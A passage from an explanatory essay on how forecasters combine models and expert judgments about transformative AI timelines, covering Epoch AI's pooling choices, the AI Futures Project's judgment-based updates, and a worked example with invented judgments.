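Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can represent the chance that they are right. This gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median of 2089. The figures in the table give 29%; the results differ because Epoch AI averaged curves fitted to each forecast, not the figures themselves. For the judgments, it used a logarithmic pool, because each person had already considered the evidence as a whole. It gave the largest weight, 40%, to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a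 strong record. This pool gave a 57% chance by 2050, with a median of 2045.

The models' combined chance of transformative AI by 2050 depends more on their weights than on the pooling rule. A logarithmic pool of the table gives 24%, while a linear pool gives 29%. But the linear pool gives 41% with the weights of the Epoch AI staff member who trusted the biological anchors most, and 16% with the weights of the one who trusted them least. Epoch AI warned that the pooling rule affects the combined timeline even more than the weights do. That may be true of the median date, because some of the models put much of their probability centuries away.

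Epoch AI described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming". Taken literally, this means the forecasters had evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.6, enough to raise a probability from 27% to 57%. However, Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters had extra evidence, distrusted the models, or accepted the models but used different inputs.

It would be a mistake to pool the models and the judgments as if they were independent. A commenter on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were, and assumed that Metaculus forecasts already took the models into account. Two of the other judgments came from Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, and Karnofsky, who relied on it.

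These weights are now mostly of historical interest because half the weight went to a model whose estimate of software progress was far too low, and all ten forecasts predate GPT-4.

The AI Futures Project relies less on formulas for combining arguments. Its December 2025 post describes a method it calls "intuition", in which people look at all the arguments, decide which are good, and weigh them against each other. The group thinks this judgment gets more accurate as forecasters learn more facts and consider more arguments, and helps them decide how far to trust a model. Lifland used this kind of judgment when he chose mid-2032 as the date for the automated coder, although his model gave late 2030. Readers can see how large that adjustment was and why he made it, but they can't recompute it.

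In 2026 AI Futures Project began publishing updates roughly every quarter. In the first update, it listed the reasons for each change, starting with the switch to METR's new task suite. By August the group was comparing its detailed model with simple calculations based on uplift and revenue, but it still made the final forecast by judgment. Listing the reasons for each change makes it easier to notice when the same evidence is counted twice, provided that the group also states in each update which earlier reasons a new one replaces.

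When averaging forecasts, a detailed scenario's date shouldn't be treated as a median. Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the *AI 2027* team thought the scenario's timing was among the most likely, or close to the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication.

### One forecast from prior to final distribution

This example uses invented judgments to show how to combine simple arguments with detailed evidence. A forecaster at the end of 2026 wants a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive.

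She starts with Davidson's rule based on researcher-years, a first-trial probability of 1/300, and a research workforce that keeps growing by 11% a year (judgment 1). Under these assumptions, there have been 175 failed trials so far, and each year adds 2.5 more trials. The chance of AGI is then 2% (10/484) by 2030, 5% (25/499) by 2036, and 15% (85/559) by 2060. The remaining 85% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2060 or never.

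Next she considers what AI systems can do. She asks how likely systems as capable as those of 2026 would be if AGI were going to arrive in each period, and settles on relative likelihoods of 30 for arrival by 2030, 25 for 2031–2036, 8 for 2037–2060, and 1 for later or never (judgment 2). She makes one judgment for time horizons, uplift and benchmark scores together because they overlap. She leaves out the growth of the workforce because the prior already includes it. Multiplying each period's prior by its likelihood gives

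2 × 30 = 60, 3 × 25 = 75, 10 × 8 = 80, 85 × 1 = 85

These add up to 300, so the probabilities are 20%, 25%, 27% and 28%.

All of this assumes that the measured abilities are relevant to AGI. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they aren't, in which case she would return to her prior of 5% (judgment 3). Her probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 5%, or 33%.

Finally, she compares her forecast with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's answers imply about 53% by 2060, and she guesses they also imply 5% by 2030 and 15% by 2036 (judgment 4). The experts have seen mostly the same evidence as she has, so she averages the two forecasts instead of updating on theirs. Both forecasts are overall judgments, so she uses a logarithmic pool, with equal weights because she has no good reason to prefer either (judgment 5).

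| Step | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (judgment 1) | 2% | 5% | 15% | 85% |
| Evidence from AI systems (judgment 2) | 20% | 45% | 72% | 28% |
| Allowance for a wrong argument (judgment 3) | 15% | 33% | 55% | 45% |
| Expert panel (judgment 4) | 5% | 15% | 53% | 47% |
| Final forecast (judgment 5) | 9% | 23% | 54% | 46% |

Her median falls in the late 2050s. A linear pool would have given 24% by 2036 instead of 23%, so the choice of pooling rule makes little difference here.

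A first-trial probability of 1/100 raises the 23% to 25%. Halving the first three likelihoods lowers it to 20%, as does raising the allowance for a wrong argument from 30% to 50%. Leaving out the panel raises it to 33%, the largest change of the four. She should therefore think hardest about whether the panel deserves equal weight, given that it answered in April and May and used a demanding definition of AGI.

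A mistake in the second step would have been worse than any of these. If she had treated uplift as independent of time horizons and applied the same likelihoods twice, the evidence would have raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 5% to 84% instead of 45%.
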